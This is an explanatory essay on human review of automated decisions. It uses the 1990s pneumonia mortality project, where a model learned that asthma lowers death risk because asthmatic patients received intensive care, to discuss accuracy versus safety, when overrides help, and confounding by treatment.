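# Human review of automated decisions: accuracy, safety and the pneumonia–asthma case

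## What does it mean to have a person review a model's decisions, and when can it help?

In the mid-1990s, a computer model trained on the hospital records of pneumonia patients learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, but only because hospitals had treated them so intensively. A model that used this rule to send asthmatic patients home would have endangered them.

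Human review is the usual safeguard against errors like this one. It means that a person can check a model's output, and change it, before it takes effect. A model here is a program that has learned from past cases to predict something about new ones, such as whether a patient will die or whether a scan shows a tumour. Many organisations automate a decision only if somebody reviews the results. The review may not improve the decisions, but its effect can be measured.

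### Reviewing the model and reviewing the case

Human review can mean reviewing the model or reviewing individual cases. When experts review the model, they examine what it has learned before anyone uses it on a patient. The asthma rule was found this way. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a system whose rules people could read, recognise as dangerous and delete. In case review, a person looks at the model's output for one patient or applicant at the time of decision and accepts or overrides it. An override is any departure from the model's output, right or wrong.

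Reviewing individual outputs and reviewing the model itself catch different mistakes. A doctor who sees "low risk" beside an asthmatic patient's name may well object, but she can't tell from that one output that the model has the pattern backwards for every asthmatic. An expert who reads through the model's rules can find that error, but won't notice that a nurse mistyped one patient's blood pressure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for systems already in use. In "real-time" oversight, for example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, while in "systemic" oversight a developer watches performance over many cases and retrains the system when it drifts.

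A person can review the case itself in several ways. In the strictest, nothing happens until a person approves the output. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives the example of software that picks candidates for a clinical trial while a researcher confirms the selections. In second reading, the person and the model judge the same case separately, and a disagreement prompts a closer look. In deferral, the model decides the cases it can handle and refers the rest to a person. The same paper describes deferral for reports of drug side effects, where the software processes the non-serious ones and people take over when it can't interpret an event or when the event's seriousness is in doubt. In monitoring, the model acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong.

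If the reviewer steps away, decisions wait under approval but go through under monitoring. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving each decision gives the strongest control but is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, while monitoring keeps the speed but relies on vigilance that fades. Looking only at aggregate performance scales best, but it reveals harm to individuals late.

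### The trouble with "human in the loop"

These arrangements are popularly called "human in the loop", and several recent papers argue that the phrase is too vague to guarantee anything. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a typical definition that requires only human input "at some level". They note that the loop comes from remotely controlled machinery, where sensors send information to an operator and the operator sends instructions back. A system that sorts patients or loan applications has no such return path. They compare the phrase to greenwashing and suggest that anyone who sees it should ask what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for that effect.

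The phrase "human in the loop" is vague partly because of its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three roles: the pilot who must prevent harm, the officer who must authorise the use of a weapon, and the user whose corrections help train a machine-learning system. Only the first two are safeguards. A person who labels training data is also "in the loop" but doesn't protect any particular patient.

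Even a person with a genuine reviewing role may lack the power to carry it out. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements where the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to do the job. It proposes explicit tests of reviewing power, including minimum time budgets and access to the primary evidence. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes a more radical criticism, based on policing. It accepts that an officer can sensibly oversee a narrow tool, since the officer only has to decide whether its output fits the wider context. But when a general-purpose system does the analysis itself, the paper argues, checking it properly takes the time and attention that the system was supposed to free up, so the system can't deliver both the promised savings and the promised safety.

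That argument is strong for open-ended work such as analysing case files. It is weaker for yes/no decisions, which may take a minute to review and where the correct answer often becomes known later, so researchers can count how many errors a reviewer caught and how many she introduced. Most of the evidence on human review concerns yes/no decisions.

### Accuracy is not safety

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. It counts every mistake equally, which is rarely appropriate in medicine.

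*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), a paper from the pneumonia project, describes a series of models built to pick out low-risk patients and tested on 4,352 people in hospital with pneumonia, of whom 451 died. The most accurate model listed was right 89.9% of the time, but it labelled almost everybody low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. Labelling every patient low-risk would have been right 89.6% of the time. The researchers then had the program weigh a death in the low-risk group 30 times as heavily as a survivor in the high-risk group. Accuracy fell to 44.6%, and deaths in the low-risk group fell to 15. The clinicians on the project wanted a death rate of around 1% among patients labelled low-risk. The less accurate model met that standard, while the most accurate model's low-risk group had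 a death rate about ten times as high as the clinicians wanted.

Two standard measures, sensitivity and specificity, separate the two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. If deaths are the cases to detect (Ambrosino and colleagues use the opposite convention), the accurate model had a sensitivity of 6% and a specificity of 99.5%. The cautious model had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 39%.

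Most models produce a probability, and someone must choose the threshold above which a patient counts as high-risk. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) discuss a model with an AUC of 0.91 that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but the model's recommendation would then be against the more extensive cancer surgery even for women at extremely high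 risk. A model with a high AUC therefore ranks patients well but can still lead to unsafe decisions.

Choosing a threshold means weighing the harms of the two kinds of error. For the ovarian model, doctors often use 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated properly. This treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless operation. Clinicians consulted from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, or harm ratios from 19 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1. So reasonable doctors differ by more than a factor of ten in how they weigh the two harms.

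A model can also cause harm by leaving something out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate thousands of possible actions in real consultation cases by how much good or harm each would do, then scored AI systems' advice against those ratings. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. This is a problem for case review, because a doctor can presumably strike out a bad recommendation more easily than she can notice a missing one.

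### Better than whom?

A study of human review can measure how well the person does alone, how well the model does alone, and how well they do together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use these measurements to define two standards. Augmentation means that the person does better with the model than alone, and synergy means that the two together do better than either does alone.

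The gap between the standards can be large, as one experiment they discuss shows. Participants used the same interface, with a model of the same accuracy, on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the model 73%, and people with the model 69%. That is augmentation of 14 points, and it would have looked like a success in a study that didn't test the model alone, but the model was more accurate without people. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the model 73%, and the two together 90%, which is synergy.

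Studies often don't report how the model performs alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a running synthesis of experiments with generative AI, only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects had a result for the AI alone. Comparing people using AI with people working alone (augmentation) is still the right standard where law or ethics rules out full automation. But testing whether a reviewer improves an automated decision requires a comparison with the model alone.

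### When overrides help

For a yes/no decision, simple arithmetic gives the condition under which review raises accuracy. Say the model is right with probability a. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct outputs. Of the correct outputs, a(1 − f) survive. Of the wrong ones, which make up 1 − a of the total, the reviewer turns a share c into right answers, since with two options the opposite of a wrong answer is the right one. So:

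accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Subtract a, and the net effect of review is c(1 − a) − f·a. Review helps only if c(1 − a) exceeds f·a.

If a model has accuracy a = 0.90 and a reviewer catches half its errors (c = 0.5), then in 1,000 cases the model makes 100 errors and the reviewer fixes 50. If she wrongly overturns 3% of the 900 correct outputs, she spoils 27, and accuracy rises to 92.3%. If she wrongly overturns 8%, she spoils 72, and accuracy falls to 87.8%, even though she catches just as many errors. If the model improves to a = 0.99, it makes only 10 errors and she fixes 5, so she does net harm if she wrongly overturns more than about 0.5% of the correct outputs.

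Rearranging the condition gives c/f > a/(1 − a). If the model is right 90% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. If it is right 99% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than ninety-nine times as likely. A reviewer who overturns outputs at random has c equal to f, and so makes any model that is right more than half the time less accurate.

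The formula does not include the reviewer's own accuracy. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can still improve its decisions if she knows which cases it gets wrong, and a more accurate reviewer can still make them worse. In practice, people who are better at a task are probably also better at judging when to trust the model, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest. That would fit the results for the birds and the hotel reviews. With the birds, the model made 27 errors per hundred pictures, and people and the model together were 17 percentage points more accurate than the model alone, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors.

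An equivalent test uses only the overrides. In a yes/no decision, each override either corrects a wrong output or changes a correct one to a wrong one, so review raises accuracy exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts the same two outcomes, calling them "rescues" and "regressions", for methods that overrule the majority vote of several AI answers. With more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

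Reviewers can't just choose a high c and a low f. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. A more suspicious reviewer acts on weaker evidence, which raises both c and f. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, lowers c. To widen the gap between c and f, a reviewer needs better information or more skill in using it.

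There may also be little for a reviewer to correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared human raters with a language model and found that the model was wrong and the humans right on just 8.9% of items, so those raters could have corrected the model on at most that share. Simply combining the two sets of judgements gained 0.4 percentage points over the model alone.

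All this treats errors as equal, and the pneumonia figures show how misleading that can be. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous disease, and that a model misses 20 of them and raises 80 false alarms. A cautious reviewer catches 15 of the 20 missed patients, but she also sends 40 healthy people for treatment whom the model had correctly cleared. A second reviewer, who dislikes false alarms, dismisses 60 of the 80, along with 10 alarms that were real. Count a missed case as nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the ratio behind the 10% threshold for ovarian tumours:

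| | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20 | 80 | 90.0% | 260 |
| With the cautious reviewer | 5 | 120 | 87.5% | 165 |
| With the reviewer who dismisses alarms | 30 | 20 | 95.0% | 290 |

The cautious reviewer makes the decisions safer but less accurate, while her colleague raises accuracy by five points but does harm. These judgments depend on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. The cautious reviewer prevents 15 missed cases but adds 40 false alarms, so her overrides help only if a missed case is at least 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor who set the threshold at 40%, which implies that a missed case is only 1.5 times as bad, would conclude that the reviewer should have left the model's decisions unchanged.

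## What happened in the pneumonia project of the 1990s?

The asthma rule came out of the Cost-Effective Health Care project at the University of Pittsburgh, where pneumonia specialists worked with machine-learning researchers from Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. Pneumonia was the sixth leading cause of death in the United States. In 1987 it led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions, at a cost of over $3 billion. The researchers wanted to find as many patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home, where care is cheaper and people with a mild case are usually more comfortable.

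Ambrosino and colleagues describe a model meant to advise doctors who were unsure whether to admit a patient. Ideally, it would need only a few findings and be simple enough to work out on paper. The doctor would still make the decision, so the plan included human review of each case from the start.

### The patients and their records

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) is the main report on the project's first dataset. The study used the records of 14,199 adult inpatients with pneumonia at 78 hospitals in 23 states between July 1987 and December 1988, of whom 1,542 (about 11%) died. A company called MediQual had collected the records to compare hospitals' death rates after allowing for how ill their patients were. From more than 250 items in the database, clinical experts chose 46 that they knew or suspected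 to be linked with death, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. Asthma was one of the 46, recorded as yes or no.

The database contained only hospital patients, so it held no information about how patients fared when doctors sent them home. Cooper and colleagues therefore assumed that patients with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They thought a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would provide the ideal data, but they ruled it out as unethical because it would have sent some very sick people home.

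The tool was supposed to help a doctor decide whether to admit a patient, but the database recorded the most abnormal value of each finding during the first 48 hours in hospital, which could have been measured after that decision. The database also used the same code for a normal finding and for one that the medical record didn't mention. A "no" under asthma could therefore mean that the patient didn't have asthma or that nobody had written it down.

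### Eight models with similar results

The researchers compared eight methods, training the models on 9,847 of the patients and testing them on the other 4,352. One was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of findings into a probability. Another was a neural network, which passes the findings through layers of simple units connected by weights that are adjusted during training. A third, a nearest-neighbour method, looked up the 400 most similar past patients and counted how many had died. The other five were a rule learner, three Bayesian methods and a kind of decision tree.

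To compare the eight models, Cooper and colleagues used each one to select the patients with the lowest predicted risk of death, first about 10% of the test group, then 20%, and so on up to 60%. They then counted how many of the selected patients had died. When about 30% were selected, the death rate was below 1.5% for every model. Across the whole range, the eight models' death rates were within one percentage point of each other.

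The clinicians were aiming for a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group, so a gap of one percentage point could double it. Among the safest 30% of the test patients, that gap would amount to 13 deaths. The study was too small to settle which model was safest. The researchers estimated that they would have needed at least 27,000 patients to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and one of the other models, and more than two million for some comparisons. They did find one clear difference. When they repeated the test on new random splits of the data, the neural network beat the nearest-neighbour method at every level.

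The models differed far more in size. One version of logistic regression needed only nine variables and ten numbers, and the team had already drafted a paper form for it. The neural network used all 46 variables, including asthma, and had about 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues called it a weakness that the network was a black box, because it is hard to find out what a trained network has learned or to add medical knowledge that is missing from the data.

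### How the rule learner worked

The rule learner produced if-then rules that predicted an outcome from a patient's findings. One rule predicted survival for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5. Another predicted death for patients whose systolic blood pressure was below 60.

The program worked in two stages. In the first, it searched from general rules to more specific ones. It kept each rule that predicted well enough on the training patients and covered at least one patient the earlier rules had missed. The researchers ran this search four times, with a different minimum strength each time, and pooled the resulting rules into a set of 738.

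In the second stage, another program reduced the set of rules. It put the strongest rule at the top of a list, then scored the remaining rules again, giving extra weight to the patients the first rule had misclassified. It added the best of these to the list and repeated the process. It then tested the list at every length, starting with no rules, and kept the length with the lowest total penalty for errors on the training patients. The finished models contained between 90 and 427 rules. When rules gave conflicting predictions for a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the prediction with the larger total. If no rule applied, it labelled the patient high-risk.

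The total cost depends on how heavily a death in the low-risk group counts against a survivor in the high-risk group. Ambrosino and colleagues raised this ratio step by step from 1 to 80, and the two models described earlier had ratios of 1 and 30:

| Cost ratio | Accuracy | Share of patients labelled low-risk | Deaths in the low-risk group | Death rate in the low-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
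| 1 | 89.9% | 98.9% | 422 | 9.8% |
| 10 | 73.6% | 67.2% | 88 | 3.0% |
| 30 | 44.6% | 34.9% | 15 | 1.0% |
| 80 | 16.9% | 6.6% | 1 | 0.3% |

Every patient in this database had been admitted to hospital, which amounts to labelling everyone high-risk. That label would have been right for only the 10.4% of test patients who died, whereas the model with a ratio of 30 was right for 44.6%. The model would have sent home 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients, and 15 of those 1,521 had died in hospital. It also wrongly labelled 2,395 survivors high-risk, but they would simply have stayed in hospital, as they did anyway. The most cautious model had just one death in its low-risk group, but it would have sent home only 287 people, too few to serve the project's purpose.

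These figures cover only deaths in hospital, however. They cannot show that a model was safe to use unless the patients it labelled low-risk would have done equally well at home, and patients with asthma would not have.

### The asthma rule and the rejected network

According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule learner produced the asthma rule, which was true of the hospital records but dangerous in a tool for deciding whom to admit.

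The discovery cast doubt on the neural network, which had been a strong candidate for a clinical trial because it was the most accurate model. Nobody is reported to have seen the network make the asthma error. The researchers inferred it because the network had learned from the same kind of data. Caruana and colleagues write that the network had "certainly" learned the pattern, but Rich Caruana, a member of the original team, says in later slides, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), that it "probably" had.

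They could have checked. Anyone who suspects a pattern can run the same patient through a network twice, once with asthma and once without, and compare the two predictions. They could also have repaired the network. Caruana and colleagues list several ways: retraining it without asthmatic patients, removing the asthma variable, or recording every asthmatic patient in the training data as having died. (They concede that this last method confuses receiving intensive care with dying.)

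The network was ruled out because of misleading patterns it might have learned undetected, rather than because of the asthma error. The researchers knew about the asthma pattern only because they had read it in the rules, and the network, being more accurate than the rules, might have learned others that the rules had missed. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If hospitals also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend against admitting them, and nobody would have known to test for it.

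The team could have switched each of the network's 46 variables on and off and looked for surprising changes in its predictions. This would probably have revealed a pattern as simple as the asthma one. But in a neural network, the effect of one finding can depend on all the others. There are 1,035 possible pairs of variables and 15,180 possible groups of three, so checking every combination soon becomes impractical, and a partial search can't rule out further surprises. I think the researchers were reasonable to be cautious about a model that would influence who got a hospital bed.

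They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but the error was a negative weight, which they could set to zero or make positive. The details published in 1997 fit this account. The logistic regression model in that comparison had nine terms that combined two variables, and none involved asthma, so whatever the model had learned about asthma would have been in a single weight.

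The researchers rejected the neural network before the trial, and in his slides Caruana expresses relief that they "didn't deploy" it in 1995. It never sent asthmatic patients home, although in some retellings it did. The researchers found the pattern by reading the rules of a different model, before any patient's care depended on it, and Caruana calls the readability of those rules the key to the discovery. Other retellings wrongly credit an alert doctor who noticed an absurd prediction for one patient and overruled it.

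The second mistake matters more for judging human review. Doctors would have made the final decision on every admission, so in theory they could have overruled the network whenever it called an asthmatic patient low-risk. The researchers still considered the network too risky to try. They evidently didn't trust doctors reviewing individual cases to catch errors that a review of the model had missed.

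### How readable were the rules?

A doctor could not easily have spotted the mistake at a glance, because the list of rules was long. The first stage of the program produced 738 rules, and the finished models had 204 on average. The largest contained 1,040 separate conditions, more than the number of weights in the neural network.

The rules were readable because each one was a statement about patients that a doctor could judge. Anyone with medical training can object to "asthma lowers the risk of dying", but not to a single weight in a neural network. Reading all 738 rules was also feasible, since at half a minute each it would take about six hours and would need doing only once, before anybody used the model.

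But reading the rules one by one didn't fully reveal how the model behaved, because one rule could outweigh another. Deleting the asthma rule would also have left in place any longer rule that combined asthma with other findings. A mistake about asthma is much harder to recognise in a rule that also includes age, temperature and potassium, so the team may have been lucky that the pattern appeared in a rule about asthma alone.

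### What the choice cost in accuracy

Caruana and colleagues cite two comparisons to support their claim that the network was the most accurate model. On one dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the other, which covered 14,199 inpatients, its AUC was only about 0.02 higher. Retellings that quote only the first comparison make it look as though the researchers gave up a lot of accuracy for readability.

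The larger gap comes from a study that the group published later, with different patients and a different outcome. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used data on 2,287 patients enrolled in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax between 1991 and 1994, some of whom had been treated at home. The models predicted a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure. More than half of the dire outcomes in the test group didn't involve a death.

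In this study the network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. Oddly, logistic regression had scored higher, 0.828, when it was trained on 1,200 patients instead of all 1,601. The researchers suspected that the way it selected its variables caused the drop. With 1,200 patients the network's lead was 0.04, less than half the lead that Caruana and colleagues quote.

The rule learner did better still, with an AUC of 0.851 from just 35 rules. The neural network, an average of ten networks with about 15,000 weights each, scored 0.863. The difference was not statistically significant, though with only 79 dire outcomes among the 686 test patients, the study could easily have missed a small difference. Still, a model that doctors could read was available, with an AUC about 0.01 lower than the network's.

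Cooper and colleagues stress in the 2005 paper that small differences can matter when millions of people catch pneumonia every year. But on these figures, choosing a readable model over a more accurate one meant giving up much less accuracy than the usual account suggests.

### How reliable is the story?

Papers from the time of the project don't report the asthma rule. Ambrosino and colleagues (1995) and Cooper and colleagues (1997) both list asthma among their variables, but neither paper reports that a model found it protective. The detailed account appeared about twenty years later, in a 2015 paper co-written by Caruana, who had worked on the neural networks. In a 2017 conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that "we trained a neural net" to predict the deaths of pneumonia patients. He was in a position to know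 what happened, but he also had a case to make, since the 2015 paper promotes a new kind of readable model.

*The use of physician domain knowledge to improve the learning of rule-based models* (Ambrosino and Buchanan, 1999) may contain an earlier account, since a correction like this one would naturally come up in work on that subject. In the same year, *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues, 1999) proposed explaining a neural network's prediction for a patient by showing the most similar patients in its training data. Caruana was therefore working on the problem of unreadable medical models long before 2015, which makes it less likely that he supplied the motive in hindsight.

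The evidence for the pattern is stronger than the evidence for the story of its discovery. For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 inpatients, with the same division into training and test patients, and trained a new model that people could read. That model also associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, so the misleading pattern was in the data whatever anyone remembered about the 1990s.

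The original rule probably came from the first dataset, although this isn't specified. The 2005 paper lists the 22 variables used in its 35 rules, and asthma doesn't appear to be among them. The choice of outcome may explain why, since an asthmatic patient who went into intensive care with respiratory failure and recovered counted as a survivor in the first dataset but as a dire outcome in the second.

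The decision to reject the network is harder to confirm. The 1997 paper criticizes networks as hard to inspect and cautions that its models rest on an untested assumption about treatment at home. Both points are consistent with the later account, but the paper reports no decision against the network. The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, treats a neural network as the best model the group had.

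That paper also estimates what would happen if hospitals followed the network's advice. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, five of whom had dire outcomes. Doctors had actually sent 280 home, also with five dire outcomes. The researchers calculated that the reduction in admissions would save almost $1.5 billion a year if applied to emergency departments across the United States. The calculation assumes that the 132 patients whom doctors had admitted but the network would have sent home would have done just as well without the hospital. The asthma rule shows why this assumption can be wrong, but the paper doesn't mention the rule.

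This is consistent with Caruana's account, because the researchers called their estimate preliminary and wanted experiments before anyone relied on it, and a group can admire a model's accuracy while refusing to try it on patients. But it suggests that concern about unreadable models was less central to the group's published work than the later story implies. Caruana's account also leaves out who first noticed the rule, when they did, and who decided about the trial. I would treat the asthma pattern as established, and the reason for rejecting the network as the plausible recollection of someone who was there.

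## Why did the data say that asthma lowers the risk of dying?

When the team asked about the asthma rule, the project's doctors said it was probably a true pattern. Caruana recalls them explaining that doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals had probably admitted asthmatic patients at once, some straight to intensive care. People with asthma also pay attention to their breathing and probably seek help sooner. Fast, aggressive care had brought their death rate below that of other patients.

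This is confounding by treatment: a feature looks protective because patients who have it receive better or earlier care.

### Two different risks

Let Y be 1 if a patient dies and 0 if she survives. Let X stand for the findings in her record, x for her particular values, and A for the place of care, which is either home or hospital. The models estimated this quantity:

risk under usual care = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = hospital)

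It is the probability of death among hospital patients with findings x, given whatever treatment hospitals usually gave such patients. A doctor who is thinking of sending a patient home needs a different quantity:

risk at home = P(Y(home) = 1 | X = x)

Y(home) is the outcome the patient would have if the doctor sent her home, whether or not the doctor does. Nobody had observed Y(home) for any patient in the project's first dataset, because all of them were in hospital.

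Cooper and colleagues assumed that a low-risk hospital patient "would also have a very low probability of death if treated at home". This is reasonable for a healthy 25-year-old with a mild infection, whose risk is low wherever she is. It is wrong for a patient whose risk is low because the hospital is treating her intensively, yet a model can give both patients the same score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die when treated in intensive care, where hospitals usually put them, but that 20% would die if sent home. Of the other patients, 11% die under usual care. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them asthmatic, the records will show 5 deaths among the asthmatics and 99 among the rest. A model trained on these records will correctly learn that asthmatics die less than half as often. If the hospital then sends all 100 asthmatics home because their predicted risk is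 lower, 20 of them will die instead of 5.

A real tool would weigh many findings at once, so treating asthma as protective would do the most harm among patients who otherwise looked fairly well. One patient's other findings might put her risk of death at 2%, twice the rate that the clinicians were aiming for. In the invented records, asthma multiplies the odds of death by about 0.43, so a logistic regression would predict a risk of 0.9% for her, low enough to send her home. But if the non-asthmatic patients would do as well at home as in hospital, asthma doubles the odds of death at home, and her risk there is about 4%.

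### Why testing the model could not expose the error

More records would not have helped. Cooper and colleagues trained neural networks on samples of increasing size, from 100 patients to 6,000, and the error rate hardly fell after about 3,000. They doubted that more patients of the same kind would help. In the invented example, a million extra records or a better algorithm would only give a more accurate estimate of the asthmatics' 5% death rate in hospital, but their risk at home would still be 20%.

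The test set had the same flaw because its patients came from the same hospitals, where asthmatics had received the same care. A model that predicted asthmatics' true risk at home would seem to predict four times too many deaths, and would score worse than a model that predicted the observed 5%. In *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana notes that a model is "rewarded with high accuracy" on the test set for learning such patterns. Testing in other hospitals would help only if those hospitals treated asthmatics differently.

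The doctors could explain the rule because they knew how hospitals treat people with asthma, which wasn't among the model's variables. Checking predictions against outcomes would never have shown that the rule was dangerous, though anyone might have found it odd.

For some purposes it wasn't. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict deaths from pneumonia so that it can set its prices and put money aside for the survivors' care. The insurer's customers will receive the usual care, so the risk under usual care is the figure it needs, and leaving out asthma would make its predictions worse. The same model is therefore right for the insurer and wrong for the admission decision. (Even the insurer's figure depends on hospitals continuing to treat asthmatics as they do now.)

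### Was it really intensive care?

Retellings usually give intensive care as the reason why the asthmatics survived. The doctors' explanation was a judgment made at a meeting, however, and there are several others. They matter because they have different consequences for an asthmatic patient whom a doctor sends home:

| Possible reason for fewer deaths among asthmatics | What it would mean for treatment at home |
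|---|---|
| Hospitals treated them more intensively | Much more dangerous than the records suggest |
| They reached hospital earlier in the illness | More dangerous, unless treatment at home starts just as early |
| Doctors admitted them with milder pneumonia | About as safe as the records suggest |
| They were younger | Safe for the younger ones, and a model that includes age can allow for this |
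| They were already using inhaled steroids | Fairly safe while they keep using them |
| The records often left out asthma in patients who died | Unknown, because the pattern is an error in the records |

Later studies have found a similar pattern elsewhere. *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease* (Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues, 2014) used the records of every hospital in Switzerland from 2002 to 2010. It compared 2,700 pneumonia patients who had asthma with 2,700 who had no chronic lung disease, matched by age, sex and month of admission. The in-hospital death rate was 1.4% for the asthmatics and 4.8% for the others, even though the asthmatics had more additional illnesses on average.

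Because of the matching, age can't explain the Swiss result. It probably doesn't fully explain the American one either, because the readable model that Caruana and his colleagues later trained on the 1980s data included age and still predicted a lower risk of death for asthmatics. But age can account for some of the difference in an unadjusted comparison. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, found that asthmatics with pneumonia had similar outcomes to other patients, although they were on average nine years younger. Only 139 of the 4,079 patients in the study had asthma, which is a small group for comparing death rates.

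Dusemund and colleagues also tried to test whether asthmatics did better because they sought help sooner. They reasoned that doctors monitor heart failure patients similarly closely, so early attention should protect them too. It didn't appear to, since 12.5% of heart failure patients with pneumonia died, compared with 9.4% of their matched controls. The researchers took this as indirect evidence against the explanation, but conceded that doctors may mistake pneumonia for heart trouble and start the right treatment late. The Swiss records had no information on intensive care, steroids or the severity of the pneumonia, so the researchers couldn't determine whether seeking help sooner explained the difference.

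Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues had much better information in *Differences between asthmatics and non-asthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection*, a study of 1,520 patients in 75 UK hospitals during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Among the asthmatics, 11.2% died or needed a high-dependency or intensive care unit, compared with 19.8% of the other patients. So at most about one asthmatic in nine went to such a unit, and intensive care can't have protected the rest. The asthmatics were also no less ill when they arrived. More of them needed oxygen (36% against 26%), and about 17% of each group had pneumonia.

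Myles and colleagues then adjusted the comparison for possible causes one at a time. The unadjusted odds ratio for a severe outcome was 0.51, where 1 means no difference between asthmatics and other patients. Adjusting for age left it almost unchanged, at 0.49. Adjusting for inhaled steroids taken before admission raised it to 0.63, and adjusting for admission within four days of the first symptoms raised it to 0.64. With both adjustments it was 0.73, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

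The researchers conclude that steroids and earlier admission explain the asthmatics' advantage. That conclusion seems too strong, because an odds ratio of 0.73 still leaves part of the advantage unexplained. A model with more adjustments gave 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 1.05. The study's patients also differed from those in the pneumonia project. Their median age was 26, and most did not have pneumonia.

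The evidence on steroids is hard to interpret. In the UK study, inhaled steroids were associated with better outcomes only among asthmatics, and *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* interprets this as a sign that the drugs themselves don't protect against influenza. *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* reports no significant link between inhaled steroids and death within 30 days among 473 pneumonia patients with asthma or other chronic lung disease, but only ten of them died.

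Asthmatics are also more likely to receive steroids in hospital. During the 2009 pandemic, American hospitals gave oral or intravenous steroids to 61% of asthmatic influenza patients and 29% of the others, according to *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection*. In the UK study, asthmatics who received these drugs had about a third of the odds of a severe outcome compared with asthmatics who did not, while non-asthmatics who received them had three and a half times the odds compared with those who did not. Doctors probably gave them to non-asthmatic patients who were already deteriorating. If so, this is another case of confounding by treatment, but here it makes a treatment look harmful.

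Another way to test the usual explanation is to look only at patients in intensive care. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, studied 2,469 such patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Admission to intensive care can't explain that gap, because everyone in the study had been admitted. However, only 125 patients had stable asthma, all the data came from one medical centre, and the infections were not limited to pneumonia. Six of the 17 patients whose asthma had flared up died, so the advantage may not extend to people whose asthma is out of control.

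The advantage doesn't appear in every disease. In *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* (2021), Reyes, Hache-Marliere and colleagues combined seven studies of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 and found no significant difference in deaths between those with and without asthma (odds ratio 0.87, confidence interval 0.68 to 1.10). They had no data on how severe the patients' asthma was.

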